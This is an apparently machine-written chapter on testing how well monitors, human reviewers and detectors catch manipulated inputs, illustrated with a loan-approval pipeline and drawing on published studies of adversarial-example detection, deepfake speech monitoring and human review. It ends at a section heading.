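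Some evidence suggests that training on adversarial examples can keep uncertainty scores useful under attack. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) includes a CIFAR-10 classifier trained this way. An attack cut its accuracy from 85% to 54%, but its uncertainty still separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.87 on unaltered images. These AUCs are for detecting wrong answers, so they cannot be compared directly with the AUCs for detecting altered images.

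All of these attacks targeted only the classifier. Attacks designed to evade the detector as well are harder to catch and have defeated many published defences.

### Combining the two families

Uncertainty and outlier scores miss different inputs, so a lender might want to use both. Li, Chen and colleagues combine them in a method named DuFP. DuFP first uses the network's activations to estimate how densely the training cases of each class surround the new input. The ambiguity part of the score is the probability of the runner-up class divided by that of the predicted class. The atypicality part is one divided by the density of the predicted class, so it is high when few training cases of that class resemble the input. DuFP puts both parts on a common scale and takes a weighted average.

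DuFP gave the best ranking in 14 of 18 tests and the second best in the other four. In the tests with attacks, it scored 67 on Fashion-MNIST and 66 on house numbers, where the highest class probability had been close to random. It reached only 56 on CIFAR-10, so the combination does not reliably find successful attacks.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, are more sceptical. They added a Mahalanobis score to the highest class probability and found that this helped on some collections but not on others. They mainly argue that neither an uncertain answer nor unusual activations establish that an input comes from a different source. For example, they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to tell dogs from cats, so it represented them similarly, and the Mahalanobis detector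 had an AUC of only 0.54. Conversely, ImageNet classifiers were uncertain about photographs of several objects, even though those photographs were part of the ordinary data.

They also found that the uncertainty scores missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images, averaged over 14 ImageNet models, when the cut-off was set to accept 95% of ordinary images. Larger models did better, but even the largest made errors that no choice of score could remove.

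The same problem arises in lending, where an applicant can report a false income that looks ordinary, while a truthfully reported income of several million dollars is a clear outlier.

Researchers also disagree about whether an outlier detector should react to adversarial examples. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) criticises earlier detectors for raising needless alarms on altered images of familiar objects. This criticism makes sense if the detector is meant to find new kinds of object and the classifier still gets the altered image right. But if the alteration has flipped a loan decision, the lender wants an alarm.

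In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a vision system for landing aircraft made errors on about 20% of 2,212 test images. Different types of monitor caught largely different errors, so the gain from combining them was almost the sum of their separate gains. But false alarms often offset much of that gain.

### A monitor for deepfake speech

*Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors* (Prokeš, Staněk and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for a classifier that decides whether a recording is genuine or a synthetic imitation. The monitor withholds automatic decisions on unfamiliar recordings. It scores each recording separately, although the title refers to drift.

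For every recording, the monitor takes 1,024 activations from the classifier and measures two Mahalanobis distances, one to the genuine recordings in the training data and one to the fakes. It counts a recording as close to a group if the distance is no larger than that of 95% of the group's own training recordings. If the recording is close to only one group, the classifier's decision stands. If it is close to both (borderline) or far from both (novel), the monitor sends it for review.

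The researchers tested two classifier designs, AASIST and MHFA. They trained each on one of two benchmarks, ASVspoof 2019 or the newer ASVspoof 5, and also tested them on In-the-Wild, a more realistic collection. The table gives four of the 12 combinations. The last column is an estimate of how many fakes would get through if the system withheld the same share of recordings at random.

| Classifier and training data | Test data | Fakes accepted without monitor | Fakes accepted with monitor | Recordings withheld | Fakes accepted with random withholding |
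|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST, ASVspoof 2019 | ASVspoof 2019 | 3.20% | 0.00% | 17.9% | 2.6% |
| MHFA, ASVspoof 5 | ASVspoof 5 | 17.29% | 0.00% | 81.1% | 3.3% |
| MHFA, ASVspoof 5 | In-the-Wild | 61.72% | 0.02% | 79.5% | 12.7% |
| AASIST, ASVspoof 5 | ASVspoof 2019 | 59.43% | 0.15% | 99.7% | 0.2% |

The last row is the least impressive result despite having one of the largest reductions, because the monitor withheld almost everything and random selection would have done about as well. In the other three rows, the monitor did far better than chance, so the distances did help to identify the fakes that the classifier would have accepted.

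Many of the alarms were for genuine speech. A different speaker, microphone or compression format can make a recording differ from the training data. Prokeš and colleagues consider a cautious cut-off appropriate for forensic work and suggest adjusting it for other uses.

If some combination of activations hardly varies in the training data, a tiny difference in that direction produces an enormous Mahalanobis distance. The researchers reduced this effect by blending the covariance matrix with a simpler one that treats all directions alike. On ASVspoof 2019, this cut the share of withheld recordings from 28.1% to 17.9% for the AASIST classifier trained on that benchmark. For the corresponding MHFA classifier, it raised the share from 9.4% to 21.0%, but fewer fakes got through.

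The experiments used existing recordings, none of them made to evade this monitor, and did not include the review itself. On the In-the-Wild collection, the four classifiers would have sent 583 to 907 of every 1,000 recordings to a reviewer.

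## Sending borderline cases to a human reviewer

A reviewer can stop a manipulated application only if the pipeline sends it to them and they then recognise that something is wrong. The chance of a catch is the product of two probabilities:

P(catch) = P(sent to a reviewer) × P(recognised, if sent).

Each factor needs its own test because the remedies differ. Training reviewers doesn't help with applications that never reach them, and widening the review band helps little if reviewers approve whatever they read.

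### Catches in the worked example

In variant A, all 100 altered applications fall inside the review band and reach a reviewer. If reviewers recognise 60% of the manipulated applications they read, they catch 60. In variant B, the altered applications score between 0.60 and 0.70, which is above the band, so they never reach a reviewer and none are caught. A tester who used only just-across inputs would report a 60% catch rate and miss that well-across inputs bypass the gate.

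A random audit closes part of this gap. Suppose the lender also sends reviewers a random 2% of its automatic approvals. Variant B has 4,100 of these, so the audit adds 82 reviews a week. On average two of the 82 are altered applications, and reviewers recognise 1.2 of them. Each altered application has a 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.012 chance of being caught, so the chance of at least one catch in a week is

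1 − (1 − 0.012)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 70%.

If the manipulation continues for four weeks, the chance rises to about 99%.

This calculation treats the catches as independent, but they may not be. If all 100 applicants use the same forged payslip, a reviewer who accepts one copy would probably accept the others. Suppose there is a 60% chance that reviewers always recognise the forgery and a 40% chance that they never do. The chance of a catch is then only 52% in the first week, and it cannot rise above 60% however many weeks pass.

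The lender could also concentrate the audit on scores from 0.60 to 0.70. If all 82 reviews went to that range, reviewers would read about nine altered applications and recognise five or six, but nobody would check approvals above 0.70. Splitting the reviews evenly between that range and a random sample of higher scores would still catch about 2.7 altered applications a week in variant B.

### Rules for choosing what a person reads

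The review band in the example has fixed edges at 0.40 and 0.60. Chow's rule, a standard result in pattern recognition, sets the edges by comparing costs. Let p be the highest class probability, C the cost of a wrong decision and c the cost of a review. An automatic decision is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) · C. A review is worth its cost if this exceeds c, which means that the lender should review an application if

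p < 1 − c/C.

If a wrong decision costs $1,000 and a review costs $50, the lender should review every application with a score between 0.05 and 0.95. In the example, that is about 8,750 of the 10,000 applications each week.

This version of the rule assumes reviewers never make mistakes. If they decide 35% of the applications wrongly, each review costs $50 plus an expected $350 in errors, and the rule gives the band in the example, 0.40 to 0.60. A lender can therefore set a much more sensible band if it knows how often its reviewers are wrong as well as what they are paid.

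Chow's rule also assumes that the score is an accurate probability, but manipulation makes it inaccurate. Suppose an applicant whose true figures would score 0.45 submits false ones and scores 0.65. The chance of a wrong approval then appears to be 35%, which is too low to justify a $400 review, when it is actually 55%.

Learned deferral replaces the fixed band with a second model that estimates, for each application, whether the classifier or the reviewer is more likely to be right. It might send a self-employed applicant with a score of 0.70 to a reviewer, because reviewers have handled irregular incomes well in the past, and leave a salaried applicant at 0.55 to the classifier. Some altered applications in variant B would then reach a reviewer, and some in variant A would not. A tester can no longer tell from the score which applications go to a reviewer, so the test has to record where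 each input was sent.

The deferral model has its own weaknesses. It learns from past cases for which the lender knows both the reviewer's decision and the right one, but lenders rarely find out the right decision for people they rejected. It also uses the same false figures as the classifier, so a misstatement can change both the score and whether the case goes to a reviewer.

### The price of more review

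Widening the band sends more manipulated applications to a reviewer, but also more honest ones. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, prove that this trade-off is unavoidable for a classifier that can abstain from a decision. They count a wrong decision as an error on any input, but an abstention as an error only on an unaltered input. Enlarging the abstention region, wherever it lies, always raises the error rate on unaltered inputs and lowers it on altered ones. The rise comes entirely from extra abstentions, since the decision boundary doesn't move.

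In variant B, moving the upper edge of the band from 0.60 to 0.70 would send all 100 altered applications to a reviewer. Reviewers would read 1,800 applications instead of 900, and at a recognition rate of 60% they would catch one altered application for every 15 extra reviews. This gain is uncertain despite the theorem, because the proof compares the two regions on the same altered inputs, and applicants who can adjust their figures further may move past the new edge. The proof also counts every abstention on an altered input as a success, although reviewers may approve some of those applications.

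Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, criticise earlier work on robust classifiers for not penalising rejection, or declining to decide, when an input has been altered. This makes classifiers that reject too much look better than they are. One digit classifier did well on the usual measures, yet for nearly every test image, some tiny change would make it decline to answer. Chen and colleagues propose a penalty for rejection that is highest for unaltered inputs and falls as the change grows, because a classifier should still answer correctly after a small change, while declining may be best after a large one.

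They also show that rejecting inputs close to its boundary can improve a classifier, but only under certain conditions. A wider strip of rejected inputs protects against larger changes but makes needless rejections after small changes more likely. In lending, the small changes include harmless ones, such as an honest applicant rounding their income. Needless reviews take reviewers' time away from other files, so someone who deliberately moves harmless applications into the strip can weaken the gate without getting any false approvals.

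### Radiologists and altered mammograms

The 60% recognition rate in the example is invented. Real rates vary widely even among specialists, as Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) found in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*. They trained a classifier to detect breast cancer, using 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women. They then trained image generators to insert cancerous tissue into healthy mammograms or remove it from those that showed cancer.

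The classifier had correctly labelled 363 of the original test images. The altered versions fooled it in 251 cases, or 69%. Removing cancer from the image fooled it in 42 of 44 cases, and inserting cancer did so in 209 of 319.

Five breast-imaging specialists then looked at 436 images, half of them altered, and marked each as real, not real or unsure. They studied 100 training examples, each showing an original, its altered version and the difference between the two side by side. After this training, they judged 440 new images, again half of them altered.

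| Radiologist (years of experience) | Altered images recognised before training | After training | Real images recognised before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 2 (13) | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 3 (12) | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 4 (7) | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| 5 (under 1) | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

The recognition rate means little without the error rate on real images. After training, Radiologist 2 recognised 65% of the altered images, up from 51%, but also wrongly called 51% of the real images fake, up from 35%. The training made this radiologist more likely to say "fake" but no better at telling the two kinds apart. Radiologist 3 did improve, with hardly any loss of accuracy on real images. Radiologist 5 did worse than random guessing after training, recognising 27% of the altered images and misjudging 35% of the real ones. Five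 participants are too few to establish which reviewers benefit from such training, so a lender should measure the effect of its own training before relying on it.

The figures do not give the second factor in the formula directly. Zhou and colleagues chose the altered images at random, so the sample included some that had failed to fool the classifier. The radiologists also knew that some images might be fake, which would make detection easier than in a clinic. But they had no access to patients' histories or earlier scans, which could have exposed a sudden change.

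An altered mammogram or a loan form with a false income may contain no sign that it is wrong about the person. But Zhou and colleagues argue that an expert can easily catch an image with invisible noise, which leaves the visible content unchanged, because the classifier's verdict will not match what the image shows.

### Internet users and altered phishing pages

Phishing pages imitate a company's website to steal passwords or payment details. An attacker who alters such a page to get past a detector still has to fool the person who opens it. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, tested whether such alterations make a page look more suspicious. Their 470 participants were ordinary internet users in the US, so the results are only indirect evidence about trained reviewers.

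Every participant saw seven genuine pages and eight phishing pages. For half of the participants, all eight phishing pages were unaltered. The other half saw four phishing pages that the researchers had altered to evade their own detector and four real phishing pages that had evaded a commercial one. All participants knew they were looking for phishing, so Yuan and colleagues treat the results as an upper limit on what users would notice in daily life.

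| Phishing page | Share of judgements that identified it as phishing |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 51% |
| Typos added | 85% |
| Images added at the bottom, password made visible, or background image added | 50–56% |
| Real pages that evaded a commercial detector | 63% |

Participants in the study by Yuan and colleagues detected about 50% of the altered pages and did no better on unaltered ones. Without the unaltered pages for comparison, readers might have attributed that detection rate to clever alterations. A lender should likewise give its reviewers some bad applications that contain no false figures. If reviewers approve half of those as well, manipulation is not the main problem.

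Participants could also reach the right verdict without noticing the alteration. When they explained their judgements, only 13% of the usable answers about pages with added images mentioned those images. The figure was 8% for visible passwords and about 4% for new backgrounds, but 74% for typos. A reviewer who rejects a manipulated application because of the applicant's high debts prevents a bad loan but doesn't discover that the stated income is false, and so won't warn anyone about similar applications. A tester should therefore record the reviewer's reason as well as the decision.

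Familiarity with a brand did not help either. Participants were slightly more likely to misjudge pages that imitated brands whose websites they visited often. Yuan and colleagues suggest that overconfidence may be the reason.

### Threat image projection

Airports run this kind of test during everyday work. Security screeners inspect X-ray images of passengers' bags for guns, knives and bombs. Real threats are so rare that a screener could miss most of them for years without anyone finding out. A technique called threat image projection merges a stored X-ray of a threat with the image of a real passenger's bag, so the bag appears to contain a weapon.

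A message tells the screener whether they detected or missed a projected threat. A message also appears if the screener raises an alarm about a bag with no projected threat, as Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) describe in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*. That alarm could concern a real weapon, so the screener needs to know that it was not part of the test.

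The system measures the share of projected threats each screener detects. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found an average detection rate of 88% at the European airport they studied and cited earlier figures of about 80% and 90%. At many airports under EU rules, screeners whose rate is too low must take remedial training and pass a test before resuming work.

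Screeners who score well on projected threats may not do as well on real ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners. The methods differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to raise doubts about relying on projection alone.

Unrealistic images may be part of the reason. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images from their own airport. After the researchers corrected for having sampled extra misses, 34% of the images had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scenario. A weapon might appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie on top of a small purse where no one would hide it. Such images were much more common for loose items in a tray (65%) than for bags and suitcases (8%). Among the bags, they were also more common when the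 threat was easy to see, so they may have inflated the detection rate.

The same could happen with test applications. If they all list the same employer or lack the usual attachments, reviewers may learn to recognise the test instead of the manipulation. A lender can reduce this risk by starting from real past applications, removing personal details and changing only what a dishonest applicant would change. It also has to remove each test application before paying out any money.

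The point where a test application enters the pipeline also affects what it measures. If the lender puts it straight into a reviewer's queue, it tests only whether the reviewer recognizes it, as projection does at airports. If it enters as an ordinary application, it also tests whether the system sends it to a reviewer.

The results also need to reach someone who can act on them. GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, reported in 2016 that individual US airports had not sent complete projection results to a national database, which limited their use in training. The US screening agency issued new procedures later that year.

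### Rare targets and feedback

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even if each target is as easy to see as before. Psychologists separate two possible causes. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well someone can tell targets from other items. The criterion, written c in this field, measures how much evidence they want before they report a target. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

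detection rate = Φ(d′/2 − c) and false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c).

A reviewer with d′ = 2.5 and a neutral criterion of 0 detects 89% of manipulated applications and wrongly flags 11% of honest ones. If the criterion rises to 0.75, the reviewer detects only 69% and wrongly flags 2%, even though their ability to tell the applications apart has not changed.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to see whether the criterion or sensitivity changes when targets are rare. Each comparison had one condition with targets in at most 30% of trials and another with targets in roughly half. When targets were rare, the criterion rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while sensitivity did not change consistently. Professionals were not clearly less affected than novices. Smaller studies tended to report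 larger shifts, a possible sign of publication bias, so the true average may be lower.

This weakens the audit in the worked example. Altered applications make up 10% of what reviewers read in variant A, but only about 2.4% of the audit in variant B, and none of it in weeks when nobody submits one. Reviewers who expect to find nothing may recognise fewer than 60% of the altered applications they read. If the rate falls to 40%, the audit would catch an average of 0.8 a week, and the chance of catching at least one in a week would fall from 70% to 55%.

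Inserting known targets can counteract the low-prevalence effect. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to find a letter T among Ls when only 10% of the displays contained one. Adding 50 displays with a T, each followed by feedback, raised the detection rate on the ordinary displays without a noticeable rise in false alarms.

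In another of their experiments, students searched for either a T or an O, and one of the two appeared in 80% of the inserted displays. Detection of this letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while detection of the other rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, an increase small enough to be due to chance. A lender that tests its reviewers only with false incomes may therefore make them better at spotting false incomes without helping them notice hidden debts. Letters are much simpler than loan files, though, and Becker and colleagues leave open whether varied examples of a broad category would improve detection across the whole category.

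Feedback can make people more or less willing to report a target. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion rose more when people received feedback after every trial. They suggest that people learn how rare targets are from being told repeatedly that there was none. Becker and colleagues gave feedback only on the inserted displays, so their participants got no such confirmation. Insertions without feedback also helped their students, mainly on the letter that appeared often, which suggests that the insertions worked largely by making targets seem more common. These results favour a lender telling reviewers promptly which test applications they caught or missed, without sending a "correctly approved" message for every honest one.

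Other evidence is less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and these also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known targets did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. A second reviewer may be safer for a lender, although it doubles the work.

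### Time, evidence and deference to the score

Suppose the lender has five reviewers who each work five eight-hour days a week. With 1,000 applications, they have 12 minutes for each. The 82 audits reduce this to about 11 minutes, and a band that extends to 0.70 would leave less than seven. The effect of losing those minutes depends on how reviewers would use them. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the two radiologists who took the most time were among the least accurate. People who find a task difficult may take longer over it, so this result doesn't show that hurrying is harmless. Extra time is also of little use if the file contains nothing that could expose the manipulation.

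The recognition rate depends on how often reviewers have evidence that could reveal the false figure and how often they then notice the problem. If such evidence is available for 75% of altered applications and reviewers notice the problem in 80% of those, they recognise 60% overall. A reviewer who sees only the features that the classifier used may be unable to detect a false but plausible income. One who also sees the job title might question a part-time cashier's reported income of $140,000 a year. A payslip allows a direct comparison, unless the applicant forged it too. A record sent directly by the employer or bank is harder to falsify.

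A tester should include the supporting documents that a reviewer would normally see. If an altered application reports an income of $55,000 and the attached payslip still shows $50,000, the reviewer has a fair chance to notice the mismatch. If the tester changes the payslip as well, the test measures whether reviewers can spot a forged document. If real files normally include a payslip, leaving it out would make reviewers look worse at catching altered applications than they are.

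Reviewers may also defer to the classifier. If they accept its decision without much thought in 30% of cases and recognise 60% of the manipulated applications in the rest, the number caught in variant A falls from 60 to 42. Deference could be a greater problem in the audit, because a reviewer who sees a score of 0.65 may assume there is little to check, whereas one who sees 0.52 can tell that the decision was close.

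The lender can measure how much reviewers defer to the score by hiding it from some of them. Suppose each group reads 100 altered applications, and the reviewers who cannot see the score catch 60 while the others catch 45. The difference is about 2.1 standard errors, so chance alone would rarely produce it. Audited approvals should go into the same queue as applications from the review band, without a label, because reviewers could infer from a label that the classifier was fairly confident.

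## Testing detection and testing evasion

A monitor can catch every manipulated input a tester prepares and still miss the ones a determined applicant would submit. In a detection test, the tester runs the monitor on manipulated inputs that were prepared without taking the monitor into account. In an evasion test, the tester plays an adversary who takes the monitor into account and tries to get a wrong decision without triggering an alarm.

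### Four outcomes

An altered input may or may not flip the decision, and in either case the monitor may or may not raise an alarm. Suppose a tester alters 150 applications that the pipeline had rightly rejected. The monitor is the lender's review band, so an alarm means the application goes to a reviewer.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Decision flipped | Detected manipulation: 60 | Undetected wrong approval: 40 |
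| Decision unchanged | Alarm about a failed attempt: 45 | Failed attempt without an alarm: 5 |

The detection rate is 60 out of 100, or 60%, because only 100 of the altered applications crossed the boundary. Dividing all 105 alarms by all 150 applications would give 70%. The failed attempts raise the figure because most stop just below the threshold, inside the review band. An alarm about a failed attempt may still help the lender, since the same person could try again, but it did not prevent a wrong approval.

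Only the 40 undetected wrong approvals count as successes in an evasion test. An adversary could avoid every alarm by submitting applications that the pipeline rejects with high confidence, but would gain nothing.

### The relation between the two tests

Let A(x) be 1 if the monitor raises an alarm on input x, and 0 if it does not. For a detection test, the tester takes n original applications and prepares one altered version of each, xᵢ′, that flips the decision. The detection rate is

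D = (1/n) Σ A(xᵢ′).

In an evasion test, the adversary can replace xᵢ′ with any other version that flips the decision and stays within stated limits, such as a maximum change to the features. The lowest alarm rate the adversary can reach is

E = (1/n) Σ min A(x′),

where the minimum covers every allowed version of original i. If the prepared inputs lie within the limits, the adversary can always submit those, so E can never exceed D. A detection rate of 30% therefore means that an adversary can keep the alarm rate at 30% or below. A detection rate of 100% leaves E anywhere between 0% and 100%.

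The two can differ widely. The review band covers all of variant A and none of variant B, so the detection rate is 100% with variant A inputs and 0% with variant B inputs. If the limits allow both variants, E is 0%. A monitor can therefore pass a detection test without being robust, although failing one does reveal a weakness.

The value of E depends heavily on the limits. Take the two-feature credit model from earlier, in which an applicant at 0.44 had to move 0.05 units to reach the threshold and 0.13 to leave the band. Suppose the original scores are spread evenly between 0.40 and 0.50.

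| Largest change allowed | Applicants who can get past the band | Lowest alarm rate, E |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 24% | 76% |
| 0.15 | 85% | 15% |
| 0.17 | 100% | 0% |

The same band looks fairly strong under one limit and useless under another, so a result means little unless its limits are stated. The table also shows why the prepared inputs have to lie within the limits. With a limit of 0.10, most of the inputs in variant B would break it. A detection test on variant B would still give 0%, which is lower than the 76% an adversary could reach while obeying the limit.

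In practice, a tester has to search for the versions that avoid an alarm, and any that the search misses make the monitor look better than it is. If the search brings the alarm rate down to 40%, the true minimum is 40% or lower.

For a drift monitor, the adversary chooses a whole batch and its timing. In variant A, 100 altered applications in one week would trigger the alarm on the count just above the threshold about 94% of the time. If the limits let the adversary spread the applications over ten weeks, each week's count would rise by less than half a standard deviation. The chance of any alarm in those ten weeks would be about 6%, and about half of that chance would come from ordinary variation.

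### Ten detectors in 2017

Researchers learned from a series of failures how much the two tests can differ. By 2017, most attempts to make neural networks classify adversarial examples correctly had failed, and several groups were trying to detect such examples instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-examined ten detectors from seven papers published over the previous year.

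They tested the detectors against attackers who knew different amounts about them. One attacker did not know that a detector existed. Another knew everything about it, including its internal parameters. A third knew the type of detector and how its developers had trained it, but had no access to the finished version.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers had claimed, even against the attacker who did not know about them. The fully informed attacker evaded all ten. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and the other two helped only on simple datasets. The table gives three examples. The stronger attack is Carlini and Wagner's own search method, and the last column compares the average size of the changes with the average size needed without a detector.

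| Detector | Detection of simple attacks | Detection of the stronger attack, attacker unaware | Attacker who knew the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial inputs (digits) | almost 100% | 98.5% | always succeeded, with changes 10% larger |
| Second network that reads the classifier's inner layers (colour photographs) | 99% | 81%, with 28% false alarms | succeeded, with changes 34% larger |
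| Uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout (digits) | 96%, with under 1% false alarms | 75% | succeeded 98% of the time, with changes 80% larger |

The first detector, by Grosse and colleagues, would have passed almost any detection test on images of digits. Yet an attacker who took it into account succeeded every time, with hardly any further change to the images. The second detector passed only when the attacks were simple. Carlini and Wagner found it hard to train, so its developers might have got better results, but the false alarms alone would have made it impractical.

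The dropout detector shows how a poor search can mislead a tester. In Carlini and Wagner's first attempt to evade it, the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. If they had stopped there, they would have concluded that it was considerably robust. Instead they investigated the failure, found that the search could not make progress toward the goal they had set, and changed the goal. On colour photographs, evading this detector took changes about five times as large as before, but still invisible to people. Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken.

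Another detector relied on a quirk of the data: adversarial digits had unusual values in certain statistical components of the image. Carlini and Wagner traced these components to the border pixels, which are almost always black in the standard collection because of how its creators centred the digits. The attacks had changed those pixels slightly. The difference disappeared on colour photographs, which have no such border. A lender could make the same mistake if its test generator produced incomes such as $54,817.36 while real applicants reported round figures, because the monitor would do well in the test just by detecting the cents.

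Grosse and colleagues' group test, based on maximum mean discrepancy, had often needed only 50 adversarial examples to detect an attack, but it also did badly against the stronger attack. Carlini and Wagner found no significant difference with batches of 100 digits, or even with 10,000 colour photographs. The attacker knew nothing of the test, so the test had failed to detect an attack that wasn't designed to evade it. Carlini and Wagner concluded that statistical tests would not detect adversarial examples unless they were significantly modified. An experiment with one test statistic can't support so broad a conclusion, but it does show that the earlier success had depended on the choice of attack.

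Carlini and Wagner recommended that developers use the strongest known attacks, demonstrate that an informed attacker fails, and test on more than one dataset. They also asked developers to report the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 1%. In the lending example, even that rate would mean about 100 false alarms a week.

### Thirteen defences that had faced adaptive tests

The obvious remedy was to test each defence against an adaptive attack, one designed with that defence in mind. Few developers had done so when *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reported a way around seven of nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. Some of those defences had only made gradients useless to standard search methods, so a different search could still find adversarial examples.

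In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues put the share of defences with adaptive tests at close to zero in 2017, one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then selected 13 recent defences, almost all of which had been through such a test, and got around every one by making better use of existing techniques, without needing new ones.

Tramèr and colleagues had initially expected one of the 13, a detector, to hold. Its developers had tested it sensibly, but their search used part of its allowed change to fool components that had no effect on the outcome. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a more focused search lowered the detector's accuracy under attack from 30% to 11% in one version and from 55% to 37% in another. Doubling the number of search steps and using ten random starting points lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point.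 This suggests that the search had come close to the true minimum, although no search can prove it.

Another detector combined two checks. The first raised an alarm if random noise changed the classifier's output too much, which tends to happen when an input is very close to the boundary. The second raised an alarm if a search needed too many steps to flip the decision, as it would for an input far past the boundary. Tramèr and colleagues found inputs between these extremes that passed both checks, and reduced the classifier's accuracy on colour photographs to 0% without triggering an alarm.

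The developers' own results had hinted at a problem. Two variants of a standard attack had succeeded 8.5% and 32% of the time, although their success rates normally differ by a few percentage points at most. Tramèr and colleagues inspected the code and found that it left out a normal step of the attack, which made the attack weaker. If a monitor seems surprisingly robust, the test may therefore be faulty.

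The result shows that readers can learn little about how good an attack was from the words "we tested an adaptive attack". It does not show that every defence fails, because the researchers chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas rather than at random, and some kept part of their robustness.

Tramèr and colleagues also give an informal argument against relying on any fixed test. For any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. For example, if every altered application in a lender's test set reports an income of exactly $55,000, a rule that flags this figure will catch them all. Tramèr and colleagues therefore regard tests on earlier attacks only as a sanity check, though they still want developers to include a non-adaptive test in an appendix.

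Good evasion tests take skilled work, which limits how often a lender can run them. The best automated attack tool available in 2020 covered four of the 13 defences, and it only partly succeeded against two that the researchers' hand-designed attacks defeated completely. The tool could not be applied directly to many of the detectors.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Developers turned to detection because it seemed easier than classifying an altered input correctly. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that, with unlimited computing time, a classifier can withstand changes at least half as large as those a detector can handle.

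The proof compares a robust detector at distance ε with a robust classifier at distance ε/2. The detector gives the right answer on an original input, and on every altered version within ε it either gives the right answer or raises an alarm. The classifier has no alarm and must give the right answer on every version within ε/2.

Suppose someone has a detector that is robust to changes of up to 0.10 and wants a classifier that is robust to changes of up to 0.05. An application differs from the applicant's true record by 0.05. If the detector gives a decision, that decision is right, and the classifier uses it. If the detector raises an alarm, the classifier searches for a record within 0.05 of the submitted one that raises no alarm, and uses the decision for that record.

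This works because the two distances add up to at most 0.10. The record that the classifier finds is within 0.10 of the true record, where every decision the detector gives is right. The search always finds a record, because the true record is within 0.05 and causes no alarm.

Conversely, a robust classifier at distance ε/2 can be turned into a detector for distance ε that raises an alarm whenever a record within ε/2 of the submitted one would get a different decision. The detector works like a review band measured in features instead of scores. In the two-feature model, the lender's band from 0.40 to 0.60 extends about 0.08 units on each side of the boundary. An applicant who starts just below the band has to move about 0.16 units to get an automatic approval, so the band protects against changes twice as large as its width on one side. The drawback is that honest applicants inside the band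 also set off the alarm.

The classifier in the proof is too inefficient to use in a real pipeline, because searching all the records within a given distance can take an impractical amount of computing for a neural network. The theorem does not rule out good detectors, but it can be used to check whether a claim about one is plausible. Building a robust classifier seems to be limited more by data than by computing power, and the proof needs no extra data. A detector that would imply an astonishingly good classifier therefore deserves the same scepticism as the classifier would.

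Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. One detector for colour photographs appeared robust on at least 75% of images at a distance of 2.9. That implied a classifier with 75% accuracy at half the distance, where the best known classifier had 30%. Many of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated their results as estimates of the worst case. Some developers may have meant to claim less, but the comparison still shows that a detection rate can differ greatly from a robustness result.

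In one case, the limits on the attacker were implausibly loose. A detector of altered digits had done well against adaptive attacks that could move an image by 8.9 units, which is farther than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker with that much freedom could turn many images into real examples of another class, leaving nothing to detect. The attack used in the test evidently failed to do this. The equivalent in lending would be a limit so loose that an altered application could exactly match an honest person's record.

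The theoretical factor of two also appears in defences with mathematically proven robustness. One such classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% on colour photographs, and a detector designed for changes twice as large had 37%.

The theorem covers only systems that work from the submitted input alone, so it does not apply if the lender also checks a record sent directly by the employer or bank.

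### Monitors in combination

An adversary has to get past the whole pipeline, so separate results for each part can mislead. Suppose 90% of altered files fool a classifier and 50% avoid a drift detector. The share that does both could be anywhere from 40% to 50%, depending on how much the two groups overlap, so multiplying the figures to get 45% may give the wrong answer. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) evaluated a malware classifier, a drift detector and a limited amount of human inspection together. They found that changes that are better at fooling the classifier can make the drift detector more likely to flag the file.

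A lender should likewise count an application as an evasion only if it is wrongly approved, sets off no monitor, and either never reaches the reviewer or gets past them.

### The case for detection tests

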